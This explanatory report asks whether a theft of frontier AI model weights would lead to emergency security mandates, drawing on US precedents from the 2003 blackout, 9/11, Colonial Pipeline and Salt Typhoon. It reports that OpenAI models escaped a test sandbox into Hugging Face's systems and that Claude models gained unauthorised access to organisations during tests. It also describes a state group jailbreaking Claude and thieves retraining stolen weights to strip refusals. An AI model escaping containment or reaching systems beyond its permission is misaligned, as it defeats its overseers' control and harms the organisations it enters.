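# Whether a major model weight theft would trigger emergency security mandates on AI developers

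## What weight theft and an emergency security mandate are

Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The thief may be an outsider, an employee or a foreign state. American authorities have often imposed binding security rules on an industry only after something went badly wrong, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the 2003 blackout and the 2021 shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel line. Whether the theft of a leading model's weights would lead to such rules for AI developers depends on politics and law as much as on computer security. It also depends on how one defines "theft" and "mandate", which people use loosely.

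### Weights, and what a thief still needs

A developer trains a model by passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until the outputs improve. The final numbers are the model's weights. They determine how it processes data, recognises patterns and produces answers (Zougkalas, 2026, *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*). The weights are stored as computer files, and anyone who has those files and software that fits the model's design can run the model without its developer.

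Training a leading model takes vast computing facilities, specialised staff and billions of dollars. Someone who steals the weights avoids nearly all of that, but still needs advanced chips with enough memory to hold them and engineers who can write or adapt the software to run the model. A single copy probably needs only a few servers, while running thousands at once, for a hacking campaign or for AI research, takes a data centre. The weights are therefore worth far more to a state with its own computing industry than to a small criminal group.

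A thief also escapes the developer's restrictions. Some of these are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a thief can leave them out. For example, Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's risk report. Fable 5 has broader blocking filters, while Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered a meaningful leap in hacking ability, is available only to invited users. Someone who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5. Other restrictions are part of the weights, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. Whoever holds the weights can weaken those refusals with further training.

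Once model weights are stolen, the developer cannot recall them. By contrast, Anthropic was able to cut off unauthorised access to its models in April 2026, when it learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then among the company's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. It could do so because the model was still running on systems under its control and nobody had taken the weights. Cancelling a key would not stop someone who had the weights. The police may arrest the thief, and a court may order the files destroyed, but a single hidden copy would leave the model available for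 use.

Defenders have one physical advantage because the weight files are very large. Anthropic lists limits on outgoing bandwidth among its protections for weights, along with a rule that two people must authorise certain actions. A bandwidth limit slows a large transfer, which gives the company more time to notice it.

How much a theft harms the developer's country also depends on how capable open models are, since anyone can download their weights for free. The commentary on Anthropic's risk report describes GLM 5.3, an open model, as being as capable as Mythos 5. That is an opinion, and the best open models generally trail the best closed ones by some months. But a stolen model loses much of its value as open models catch up, so "major" is best reserved for the theft of a model that is still ahead of them.

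### Incidents that resemble weight theft

Distillation is the event most easily confused with weight theft. A rival collects a model's answers and trains its own model on them, gaining some of the original's abilities without obtaining its weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* summarises the company's working definition, under which the attacker must gather roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copying model must improve on tests of coding, hacking or biology that Anthropic considers high-risk. The company's main defence is to shorten or paraphrase the reasoning its models display, since that text would be especially useful to a rival.

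Public debate tends to treat distillation and weight theft as the same thing. In October 2026 Ro Khanna, a member of Congress, warned that Chinese theft of advanced AI models could undermine America's technological lead. Which of the two he meant is unclear from the wording in the Reuters dispatch, published in The Jerusalem Post as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. The distinction matters because the defenses differ. A developer limits distillation by watching its customers and altering what they see, and it prevents weight theft by securing its own computers and staff. Limiting distillation may also make weight theft more likely. Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes the easier ways of extracting a model's abilities.

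Attackers can also misuse a model without stealing it, by jailbreaking it, which means persuading it to ignore its safeguards. According to NDTV, a Chinese state-sponsored group jailbroke Claude in 2025 and used it against about 30 organisations around the world, with the AI reportedly doing 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. This was serious harm by a state, but no weights were stolen, so the developer could still intervene. Anthropic disrupted the activity in every case of misuse described in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026). It could not have done so if the attackers had been running stolen weights on private machines.

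Some incidents involve no human attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The models had been working with reduced safeguards, and nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three occasions on which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Rules written in response to such incidents would mainly concern how companies isolate and monitor their models, though a case in which a model copied its own weights to an outside computer would be harder to distinguish from weight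 theft.

Hackers may also take a developer's secrets without taking a model. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a 2023 case in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. Such information can help a competitor build a model but does not give them a finished one.

### The RAND scale and the reviews of December 2026

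The usual standard for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with long ties to national security work. It grades protection by the strongest attacker that a developer can probably stop from stealing its weights, by physical or digital means.

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop |
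|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

The security levels are far from evenly spaced. RAND describes the SL3 attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and the SL5 attacker as roughly a thousand experts with years and up to $1 billion. A company can be well defended by ordinary commercial standards and still be two levels below what it would need to stop a determined great power. Closing that gap takes years of work on buildings, hardware and staff as well as software.

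On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters, in a dispatch carried by The Jerusalem Post, said it could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has examined how the two companies protect themselves, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at SL3, a level she considers far too low against a state like China (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

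Faisal also reports that Anthropic disputed this account of the assessments, objecting that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair complaint about precision. An outside assessor may miss weaknesses as well as controls the company hasn't disclosed, so the difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 deserves little confidence.

The complaint is much weaker against the larger finding, because Anthropic had already conceded it. In August the company published its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, which summarises the relevant appendix, the company's protections for weights are meant to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders are out of scope, as are states that chain together "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers do not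 yet know about. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop attackers that capable, and that it was investing heavily to be able to do so.

RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insider threats, so a company that excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it promises to stop might well fall just below that level. The evidence for OpenAI is thinner. It comes from the two unnamed people, Rosen, and general estimates like the one in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which puts frontier companies as a group at roughly SL3.

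Anthropic also expects protecting model weights to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try, and it expects AI to strengthen attackers faster than defences mature. All this makes it likely that a capable state could steal a leading model's weights if it tried hard enough, though it is not evidence that anyone has. That likelihood is enough reason to ask what a government would do after a theft.

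### Three tests for an emergency mandate

An "emergency security mandate" here means a binding security requirement that a government places on developers after an incident, faster than its usual procedure would allow. Governments might also adopt security rules through that usual procedure without a theft, as some people already want. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more for their security and should be required to. OpenAI itself has urged governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. A rule that was already in progress before a theft would be weak evidence that crises produce mandates.

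Three conditions distinguish such a mandate from other government responses to a breach. It must be binding, so that a developer that ignores it faces a penalty or loses a legal permission. It must apply to the developer and not only to the thief. It must also bypass or shorten ordinary rule-making. For American agencies, ordinary rule-making usually means notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a draft, invites public responses, considers them and then issues a final rule, a process that commonly takes a year or more. A security directive from the Transportation Security Administration, which can bind a pipeline operator without a prior comment period, meets all three conditions. An emergency act of Congress would also meet them if it imposed the duties itself, but it would fail the third if it only required an agency to write rules in the usual way.

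Voluntary guidance on protecting weights does not count as a mandate, even if an agency publishes it within days of a theft. Developers might well follow it, but they may also stop when it becomes expensive. Officials sometimes describe such guidance as a first step because it could supply the text of a later mandate.

Sanctions on the thief are binding and can be quick. The government might freeze the assets of a foreign company that used the stolen weights, or forbid Americans to trade with it. This punishes the theft and may discourage others. But sanctions don't require the developer to change how it guards its models, so they fail the second test.

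A procurement clause is a closer case. If a federal department will buy AI services only from companies that reach SL4, the requirement applies to developers, and officials may be able to add it to new contracts fairly quickly. But it binds only companies that sign, and a developer can decline and keep its other customers, so the clause is a condition of sale rather than a mandate on the industry. This distinction matters less in practice the more a developer wants the government's business.

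An order restricting who may use a model is the hardest kind to classify. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) describes a case from June 2026, when a government export-control letter took two of America's most capable models offline worldwide for 18 days. Such an order is binding, falls on the developer and comes quickly, so it passes all three tests, but it lacks the security requirement that the tests presuppose. A developer could comply fully by cutting off its customers and still leave its weights no safer from a spy. The order would become an emergency security mandate if the government let the model return only on condition that the company protect the weights to some standard. The June episode is therefore evidence of how quickly Washington can act against a developer, but much weaker evidence that it would impose security rules.

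### The five premises

The claim that a major weight theft would trigger an emergency mandate, and that the mandate would do some good, rests on five premises that can fail separately. The first four concern whether a mandate would come, and the fifth whether it would be worth having.

1. Crises produce binding security rules that governments would otherwise have imposed later or never.
2. A weight theft is the kind of crisis that has this effect, even though the developer still has its model and the damage may be slow or hard to see.
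3. The public would learn of the theft. This requires that the developer detect it and that somebody disclose it.
4. Some authority has the legal power to bind developers quickly, and would be willing to use it.
5. The rules that resulted would fit the threat, which for a leading model includes the hacking agencies of foreign states.

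## How the 2003 blackout, 9/11 and Colonial Pipeline led to binding rules

Most of the evidence that crises produce binding security rules comes from a handful of American industries. Companies in these industries followed voluntary standards or fairly light regulation until something went badly wrong, and the government then made stronger protection compulsory. This took from a few days to more than five years. The lags in this section run from the event to the date a government issued or approved the first new rule that carried a penalty. A statute counts as such a rule only if it imposed duties itself, rather than just telling an agency to write rules.

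### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 the power failed across parts of eight American states and Ontario. President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Jean Chrétien set up the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force the next day. Its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) says that about 50 million people lost electricity, some for four days, and gives estimates of the American cost ranging from $4 billion to $10 billion.

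The 2003 blackout led to calls for compulsory cyber standards, although it was not a cyberattack. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had not kept trees clear of its lines, and its alarm software began to malfunction at 14:14. A dispatcher realised this only at 15:42, after high-voltage lines had started to fail. A security working group found no evidence of sabotage. It also concluded that al-Qaeda's reported claims of responsibility did not fit the facts, and that internet worms circulating at the time had not affected the companies directly involved. But the group did notice slow patching and loosely controlled access at some utilities, and it supported compulsory standards for that reason, even though these weaknesses had not caused the blackout.

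Grid companies already had technical standards for keeping the system stable. The industry body that wrote them, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), had no legal power to punish companies that ignored them. The companies funded NERC through dues they paid to regional councils, so it depended on the firms it was supposed to check. The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was that governments make the standards mandatory, with penalties.

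Congress had been close to making reliability standards mandatory for years. The Senate unanimously passed a bill to do so in June 2000, but the House never took it up, as Shirley Neff, a former economist for the Senate Energy Committee, recalled in Oil & Gas Journal's *Energy bill, blackout inquiry to top DC September agenda* (2003). By the summer of 2003, both chambers had passed versions of a large energy bill, H.R. 6, that would create an organisation to set reliability standards. The Congressional Research Service (2003) described both versions in a briefing dated 12 August, two days before the blackout.

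The bill nevertheless stalled in the Senate. The House approved a final text on 18 November 2003 by 246 votes to 180. Three days later, a Senate motion to end debate failed with 57 votes in favour and 40 against, short of the 60 it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Summary of Electricity Provisions in the Conference Report on H.R. 6*. Much of the dispute was about whether to shield the makers of a petrol additive from lawsuits, an issue unrelated to the grid. In December, a Michigan congressman wrote to the Speaker urging him to bring up the reliability provisions as a separate bill, describing them as a matter of consensus that had appeared in every major electricity bill in recent memory (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, 2003). The House still did not pass them separately.

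The following April, the task force told Congress that enacting the pending provisions was the most important step the United States could take. According to the Congressional Research Service (2005), President Bush signed the Energy Policy Act, which contained the provisions, on 8 August 2005, six days before the second anniversary of the blackout.

The act directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity, to certify an organisation that would write standards for utilities, subject to FERC's approval. The commission finished its rules for choosing that organisation on 2 February 2006, according to FERC's *Electric Reliability*, and later that year it certified NERC, by then renamed a corporation. NERC proposed 107 standards, and FERC approved 83 of them on 16 March 2007, three years and seven months after the blackout.

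### Where the grid's cyber standards came from

The electricity industry's cyber standards have a separate history that began before the blackout. In 1997, a government advisory committee found that outsiders could reach some grid controls through utilities' corporate networks. Anyone with the right telephone number could trip certain circuit breakers, and some remote-access passwords had gone unchanged for years. Utilities did little about this until FERC threatened to intervene after 11 September 2001, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NERC Acts on Electronic Security Concerns*.

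NERC responded with a temporary cyber standard, Urgent Action 1200. Its board approved the standard on 13 August 2003, the day before the blackout. Noble's *Standard Authorization Request Form* (2003), the industry's request for a permanent replacement, gives the date. Urgent Action 1200 remained voluntary until June 2006, when eight permanent standards replaced it. Under these, utilities were to identify their critical computer systems, control physical and electronic access to them, check the backgrounds of staff and prepare for incidents.

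NERC submitted the eight standards to FERC on 28 August 2006. The commission's staff published a critique in December, the commissioners proposed approval in July 2007, and about 70 parties commented. FERC approved the standards on 18 January 2008 in *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, better known as Order 706. The order took effect on 7 April, and utilities had to comply in full after a three-year phase-in.

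An older fear of hackers and the attacks of 2001 had produced the cyber standard before the 2003 blackout, though people who cite the blackout as a precedent for AI tend to treat it as the direct cause of Order 706. The blackout may have provided the political support for the 2005 act, which FERC's *Cyber and Grid Security* identifies as the source of the commission's authority over mandatory cyber standards. Even that is uncertain, since both chambers had voted for a reliability organisation before the blackout.

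The resulting rule, Order 706, was binding on the companies, but it was not an emergency mandate in the sense used here because FERC adopted it through ordinary notice and comment.

### The Metcalf shooting

Early on 16 April 2013, unknown attackers cut telephone cables near the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California, then fired rifles at the substation and disabled 17 transformers. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, needed almost a month and more than $15 million to repair it. The public noticed very little because grid operators rerouted power around the damage.

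For ten months the federal government imposed no new requirement. In early February 2014 The Wall Street Journal published a detailed account of the attack, which a recent FERC chairman described in the article as domestic terrorism. Senators wrote to the commission within days. On 7 March FERC ordered NERC to submit a physical security standard within 90 days. NERC submitted the standard in May, and FERC approved it on 20 November 2014. It required transmission owners to identify the substations whose loss could destabilise the grid and to prepare plans to protect them.

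The whole process took 583 days, compared with 1,618 for the cyber standards after the blackout, even though Metcalf was a far smaller event and caused no significant outage. It went faster because the 2005 act had already been in force for years. The act lets FERC order NERC to draft a standard on a specific matter, and FERC had already used this power in Order 706 to demand changes to the cyber standards. In 2003 the power did not exist, and Congress had to create it.

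FERC knew about the shooting in 2013, and it had the same legal power in May of that year as it had the following March. It acted 325 days after the attack but only about a month after the newspaper story. Officials may have been preparing an order anyway, so the decision can't be attributed entirely to the story, but the sequence suggests that a regulator's private knowledge of an attack is a weaker trigger for action than public knowledge.

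### One attack, four sectors

The attacks of 11 September 2001 offer the best comparison because they shocked every industry on the same day. Any industry could plausibly have been the next target, and Congress was as ready to legislate on security as it has ever been, yet some industries got binding rules years later than others.

New rules came first in aviation, the sector the hijackers had used, which already had a regulator with binding rules, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Passenger flights resumed from 13 September only under tighter measures that the FAA required of airports and airlines. Work on a larger change had begun before the attacks. Airlines hired private contractors to screen passengers, and in 1996 Congress had told the FAA to start certifying those contractors. By 2001 the agency had proposed a rule but not completed it. Congress then abandoned certification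 and put screening under federal control through the Aviation and Transportation Security Act, which became law on 19 November 2001, 69 days after the attacks. The act established the TSA and gave it responsibility for civil aviation security, as a federal appeals judge recounted in *Spokane Airport Board v. Transportation Security Administration* (Rao, 2026). It also covered other forms of transport, including pipelines, though this attracted little notice at the time.

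Security rules for nuclear plants came next, although nobody had attacked one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every reactor and can change the terms of a licence by order. It began with advisories, which operators followed voluntarily. On 25 February 2002, 167 days after 9/11, it made many of those steps mandatory through immediately effective orders covering patrols, guard forces, barriers and vehicle checks. Plants operated under these emergency orders for seven years before the commission wrote the main requirements into its ordinary regulations in 2009.

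Congress quickly passed a security law for the water industry after 9/11, but it was weak. The Bioterrorism Act of 12 June 2002 required water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their vulnerabilities, send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and prepare emergency plans, but not to fix what they found. That gap has lasted, even though the EPA told states in March 2023 to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Several states and two water associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October.

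Binding security rules took longest for chemical plants. Many plants held enough toxic gas to kill large numbers of people, and experts warned of this immediately after 9/11. Senator Jon Corzine introduced a chemical security bill in October 2001, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously the following July, but industry opposition helped keep it from a floor vote. The EPA considered using its existing powers under the Clean Air Act but feared losing in court. Congress inserted a short provision into a spending bill in October 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued rules on 9 April 2007, five years and seven months after the attacks.

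Even then the authority was temporary. Congress extended it several times, then let it lapse on 28 July 2023, which ended the government's power to enforce the programme. The House had voted almost unanimously to renew it, but one senator's objection blocked quick passage in the Senate. A binding rule adopted after a crisis can therefore expire without anyone deciding that the danger has passed.

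The fairest comparison is between nuclear and chemical plants, because terrorists had attacked neither and both held materials that could harm people far beyond the site. After 9/11, the nuclear regulator, which had power over every plant's licence, imposed binding security requirements in less than six months. No agency had clear authority over security at chemical plants, and binding requirements there took more than ten times as long, even though a bill was ready within weeks.

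### Colonial Pipeline

On 7 May 2021, criminals infected the Colonial Pipeline Company's business computers with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Colonial feared that the infection would spread to the systems that operate the pipeline, so it disconnected them from the business computers, which shut down the whole line. The company announced the shutdown on 8 May. Fuel shortages and queues at petrol stations followed along the East Coast.

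At that point the federal government did not regulate the cybersecurity of oil and gas pipelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022). The TSA had held authority over pipeline security since 2001 but had chosen only to advise operators. From 2003 its staff visited the largest operators for voluntary reviews. One to three officials would spend seven or eight hours at a company's headquarters, comparing its plans with the agency's guidelines (Parfomak and Jaikaran, *Pipeline Cybersecurity*, 2021). The guidelines included a disclaimer that the document "does not impose requirements on any person or company" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2021).

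A 2018 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the arrangement for too few staff, outdated risk assessments and uncertainty about whether the standards worked. Operators replied that regulation was unnecessary because they already ran effective programmes voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Security*. Richard Glick, then FERC's chairman, had argued for years that pipelines needed mandatory standards like those of the electricity industry, but FERC had no jurisdiction over pipeline security, according to *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines* (2021), a client note from the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. The agency that did have jurisdiction did not want to use its power to impose rules.

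The TSA issued its first binding directive on 27 May, 20 days after the attack, and it took effect on 28 May. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), published that July, gives 27 May as the issue date. A later DHS notice with the same title gives 26 May, but DHS's *Recommendation Regarding Emergency Action in Aviation* (2024) and the ratification notice published with it again give 27 May.

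The May directive came quickly partly because it required little. Operators had to report incidents, name a cybersecurity coordinator and check their own practices against guidelines the TSA had recommended for years. Parfomak and Jaikaran report that every company it covered submitted its self-assessment. The TSA didn't require specific protections until another directive on 19 July, 73 days after the attack, so Colonial shows that Washington can impose a reporting rule in three weeks, but not that it can secure an industry in that time.

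### The TSA's emergency power

The TSA acted under 49 U.S.C. 114(l)(2), which dates from the agency's creation in 2001. The court opinion in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration* quotes it. When the head of the TSA decides that a rule or directive is needed immediately to protect transport safety, the agency must issue it without notice, public comment or the Homeland Security Secretary's prior approval. The provision overrides other laws and executive orders, including any that require a cost-benefit analysis.

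The Transportation Security Oversight Board reviews the directive after it is issued, and the directive expires after 90 days unless the board ratifies it. The board's seven members are the heads of the Treasury, Defense, Justice, Transportation and Homeland Security departments, the director of national intelligence and a representative of the National Security Council, though most may send deputies. The board ratified the May directive on 3 July and the July directive on 17 August, both well within the limit. According to DHS, the board was unanimous that the July directive should be in place. The Department of Energy has no seat on the board, but DHS had asked it to review the May directive, and it agreed.

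The members all belong to the executive branch and serve the same president, and nobody from industry or Congress takes part. This check can catch a directive that another department thinks foolish, but it is a poor substitute for hearing from the companies that have to comply.

The TSA could instead have used a 2007 law in which Congress told it to write pipeline security regulations if it judged them appropriate. Hunton Andrews Kurth explains that the agency passed over this authority because it would have required notice and comment. Later events show roughly how long that process would have taken. The TSA eventually began ordinary rule-making to make its cyber requirements for surface transport permanent, and it published the proposal on 7 November 2024, three and a half years after the attack. It had taken no further step towards a final rule when a federal appeals court considered its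 rail directives in August 2025.

In the meantime, the TSA kept reissuing its directives each year, which raised the question of how long an emergency can last. It had also extended the method to railways, although they had suffered no attack comparable to the one on Colonial. It issued its first rail cyber directives in December 2021 and required further protective measures in October 2022. Two rail trade associations objected that the agency could not show emergency circumstances that justified endless renewal, and that the practice shut their members out of rule-making, according to Railway Age's *ASLRRA, AAR File Amicus Brief in Support of Railroads Suit Against TSA*. The court in *Grand Trunk* conceded that the railways' definition of an emergency had "intuitive appeal".

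The Seventh Circuit ruled against the railways on 21 August 2025, a date inferred from Bott (2025), *7th Circ. Backs TSA's Cybersecurity Rules For Railroads*. The judges held that a continuing threat from foreign hackers can count as an emergency under this statute. They noted that the national emergency over COVID-19 had lasted three years and that one concerning Iran dated from 1979. They deferred to the executive on national security and held that the duty to weigh costs applies to the TSA's regulations but not to its directives. Their one reservation was that directives are probably the wrong way to make elaborate compliance programmes permanent.

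The TSA used a different power to impose similar rules on airports. It proposed cyber requirements for large airports in August 2022, received hundreds of comments, and withdrew the proposal in November to allow more discussion. On 7 March 2023 it imposed substantially the same requirements through an emergency amendment to airports' security programmes, which needed no public comment. DHS explains that the aviation regulation the TSA relied on does not require the board's ratification, though the TSA asked for the board's opinion and received its support. Spokane's airport board sued, and the appeals court rejected the challenge on 20 January 2026. Rao declined to decide whether the amendment had needed ratification because Spokane had not first raised that objection with the TSA.

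The TSA now uses emergency procedures to impose cybersecurity rules on transport industries that have not had an attack like the one on Colonial Pipeline. The agency had held this power for almost twenty years before using it to regulate pipeline operators' computer security, and the Colonial attack seems to have made it more willing to use the power across the transport sector.

### The lags compared

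| Event and sector | Rules before | Who acted, under what law | First new binding rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, 14 August 2003: grid reliability | Voluntary NERC standards | FERC, Energy Policy Act of 2005 | 16 March 2007 | 3 years 7 months |
| Blackout: grid cybersecurity | Voluntary standard, adopted the day before | FERC, same act | 18 January 2008 | 4 years 5 months |
| Metcalf shooting, 16 April 2013: substations | No binding standard for this kind of attack | FERC, same act | 20 November 2014 | 1 year 7 months |
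| 11 September 2001: aviation | Binding FAA rules | FAA, existing powers; then Congress, Aviation and Transportation Security Act | 13 September 2001; statute on 19 November | 2 days; 69 days |
| 11 September: nuclear plants | Binding licence conditions | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, orders to licence holders | 25 February 2002 | 167 days |
| 11 September: water | No general federal security rule | Congress, Bioterrorism Act | 12 June 2002 (assessments and plans only) | 274 days |
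| 11 September: chemical plants | Mostly voluntary industry codes | DHS, spending act of October 2006 | 9 April 2007 | 5 years 7 months |
| Colonial attack, 7 May 2021: pipelines | Voluntary TSA guidelines | TSA, 49 U.S.C. 114(l)(2) | 27 May 2021; protective measures on 19 July | 20 days; 73 days |

Existing legal authority explains these lags much better than the size of the disaster does. The blackout cut off power to 50 million people and led to a cyber rule after four and a half years, while a fuel shortage of several days led to one in 20 days. The FAA, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the TSA could all bind companies on the day of the event, without asking Congress or waiting for public comments. FERC had authority over physical security by the time of Metcalf, but it had to work through NERC and ordinary procedure, so it took longer. The two slowest sectors took longer still because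 Congress first had to create the authority.

Having a draft already written also helped, but mainly when an agency could already act on it. The TSA built its May directive around its own guidelines and its airport amendment around a proposal it had just withdrawn. The Senate had passed grid reliability language three years before the blackout, and the chemical bill existed within two months of the attacks, but binding rules still took years in both sectors.

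Commentators most often mention visible disruption, and most of these cases have it. The effects of the blackout and the Colonial attack were obvious without press coverage. Metcalf fits less well because hardly anyone lost power. Attention came mainly from a newspaper story about what might have happened, which was apparently enough to prompt action by a regulator that already had the authority.

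### What a list of successes hides

All of these cases were included because rules followed them. They are a poor test of whether crises produce rules, since they leave out the crises that led to none. A fair test would count how many of an industry's serious incidents led to a mandate. Nobody seems to have done this thoroughly, but the histories of the grid and the pipelines give some idea of the answer.

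According to the task force, experts had investigated and recommended improvements after every major North American blackout since 1965, yet several causes of the 2003 blackout were "strikingly similar" to those of earlier ones. The industry had founded NERC after the 1965 blackout, but NERC's standards stayed voluntary for nearly four decades despite repeated large failures, so an observer in 2002 could reasonably have expected another blackout to lead to more reports rather than binding rules.

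The pipeline industry also had several warnings before Colonial. Parfomak and Jaikaran list intrusions into natural gas companies from December 2011, an espionage campaign against energy firms reported in 2014, and attacks in 2018 on the systems that several gas companies used to exchange data with customers. In February 2020 the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, disclosed an attack on a gas compression facility that had shut a pipeline for two days. Like the Colonial attack, it disrupted physical operations, but the shutdown was shorter and caused no queues at petrol stations. None of these incidents led the TSA to impose a binding rule. On that record, Colonial was the only pipeline attack that did, though the list is probably incomplete because companies have reasons to keep such attacks quiet.

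Reliability rules might have become law in 2005 even without the blackout, since both versions of the energy bill already included them when it happened. Colonial is much better evidence that a crisis can cause rules to be adopted. The TSA had declined to regulate pipeline cybersecurity for almost two decades and had given no sign of an imminent change, but it reversed itself less than three weeks after the attack. It is hard to believe that it would have done so in May 2021 otherwise.

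The first premise therefore holds only in a narrower form. A crisis can produce binding rules quickly when an agency already has the authority to impose them but has held off using it. If Congress must first create that authority, the crisis may start a process that takes years and can fail for unrelated reasons. Many incidents that specialists consider serious lead to no new rules.

A hacking campaign that began in 2011 resembles a theft of model weights more closely than any other pipeline incident. State-sponsored Chinese hackers targeted 23 American gas pipeline operators to prepare for future attacks, according to CISA and the FBI. They broke in quietly and did not interrupt the gas supply. The government identified the campaign by March 2012, but operators remained under voluntary guidelines for another nine years. Officials published the number of targets and the attribution to China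 on 20 July 2021, the day after the TSA issued its July directive in response to Colonial.

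## What governments did after secrets were stolen

A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, and the developer's service keeps running. In that respect the theft resembles espionage more than it does the blackout or the Colonial shutdown. After a spying case, a government may prosecute or sanction the thief, tighten security on its own systems, or impose new duties on the private company that lost the secret. Only new duties on the company would be an emergency mandate in the sense used here. American governments have seldom imposed them, though they have often punished thieves and repaired their own systems.

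### The personnel files and SolarWinds

On 4 June 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the federal government's employment records, announced that hackers had taken the files of about four million people. In July it disclosed a larger theft, of background-check records covering 21.5 million. These records included forms on which applicants for security clearances had listed their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and psychiatric treatment, so a foreign intelligence service could use them to find people to recruit or blackmail. American officials blamed China, mostly informally.

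The government responded by securing its own computers. The White House gave agencies 30 days to fix serious flaws and tighten log-ins, and the head of the personnel office resigned in July. In December Congress required agencies to encrypt sensitive data and strengthen log-ins. The same statute instead offered private companies legal protection if they chose to share information about threats. Congress passed no general security law for companies holding similar data, although Anthem, a health insurer, had lost the records of nearly 79 million people a few months before.

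The SolarWinds case involved the private sector more. In December 2020 the security company FireEye revealed that spies had hidden a back door in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the update. The spies, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, used it and other methods to enter nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies, where they read email and other files. On the day the news broke, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion. The following April President Joe Biden expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions.

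Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity on 12 May 2021, five days after the attack on Colonial Pipeline, though officials had been drafting it since the SolarWinds hack. It set deadlines for federal agencies to adopt encryption and stronger log-ins, and it started work on security standards for the software they buy. In September 2022 the government told agencies to obtain written statements from software suppliers that they followed secure development practices. This was a procurement condition, not a mandate, and the White House budget office easily withdrew it in January 2026, leaving each agency to decide what to ask for.

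The Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds in October 2023, alleging that it had misled investors about its security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025. Even if the commission had won completely, the case would only have enforced existing law on what companies tell investors, without setting a standard for protecting software.

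### Salt Typhoon and a rule that lasted ten months

A theft from telephone companies led to something much closer to an emergency mandate. In autumn 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese state hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American carriers. The hackers took call records in bulk, obtained some private communications of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. By the end of the year officials had counted nine victim companies. Phone service continued, and most customers had no way to know about the breach.

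In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company that it linked to the intrusions. The same week the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the carriers, issued a declaratory ruling, a statement of what an existing law requires. A 1994 statute obliges carriers to ensure that interceptions at their switches happen only with lawful authority. The FCC now interpreted it as requiring them to secure their networks against unlawful access generally. The ruling took effect immediately, without notice and comment. The FCC also proposed, through ordinary rule-making, that carriers certify every year that they had a cybersecurity plan.

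The ruling bound the victims, came about fifteen weeks after the first detailed press reports, and bypassed the usual procedure, so it meets all the tests for an emergency mandate. It shows that a government can regulate the victim of a theft even when the theft doesn't interrupt service.

On 20 November 2025, however, the FCC voted two to one to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, had taken over when the administration changed. The majority said the earlier commission had misread the 1994 law, and pointed to security improvements that carriers had voluntarily agreed to make. The known threat had not shrunk. In August the FBI had said the campaign reached at least 200 American organisations.

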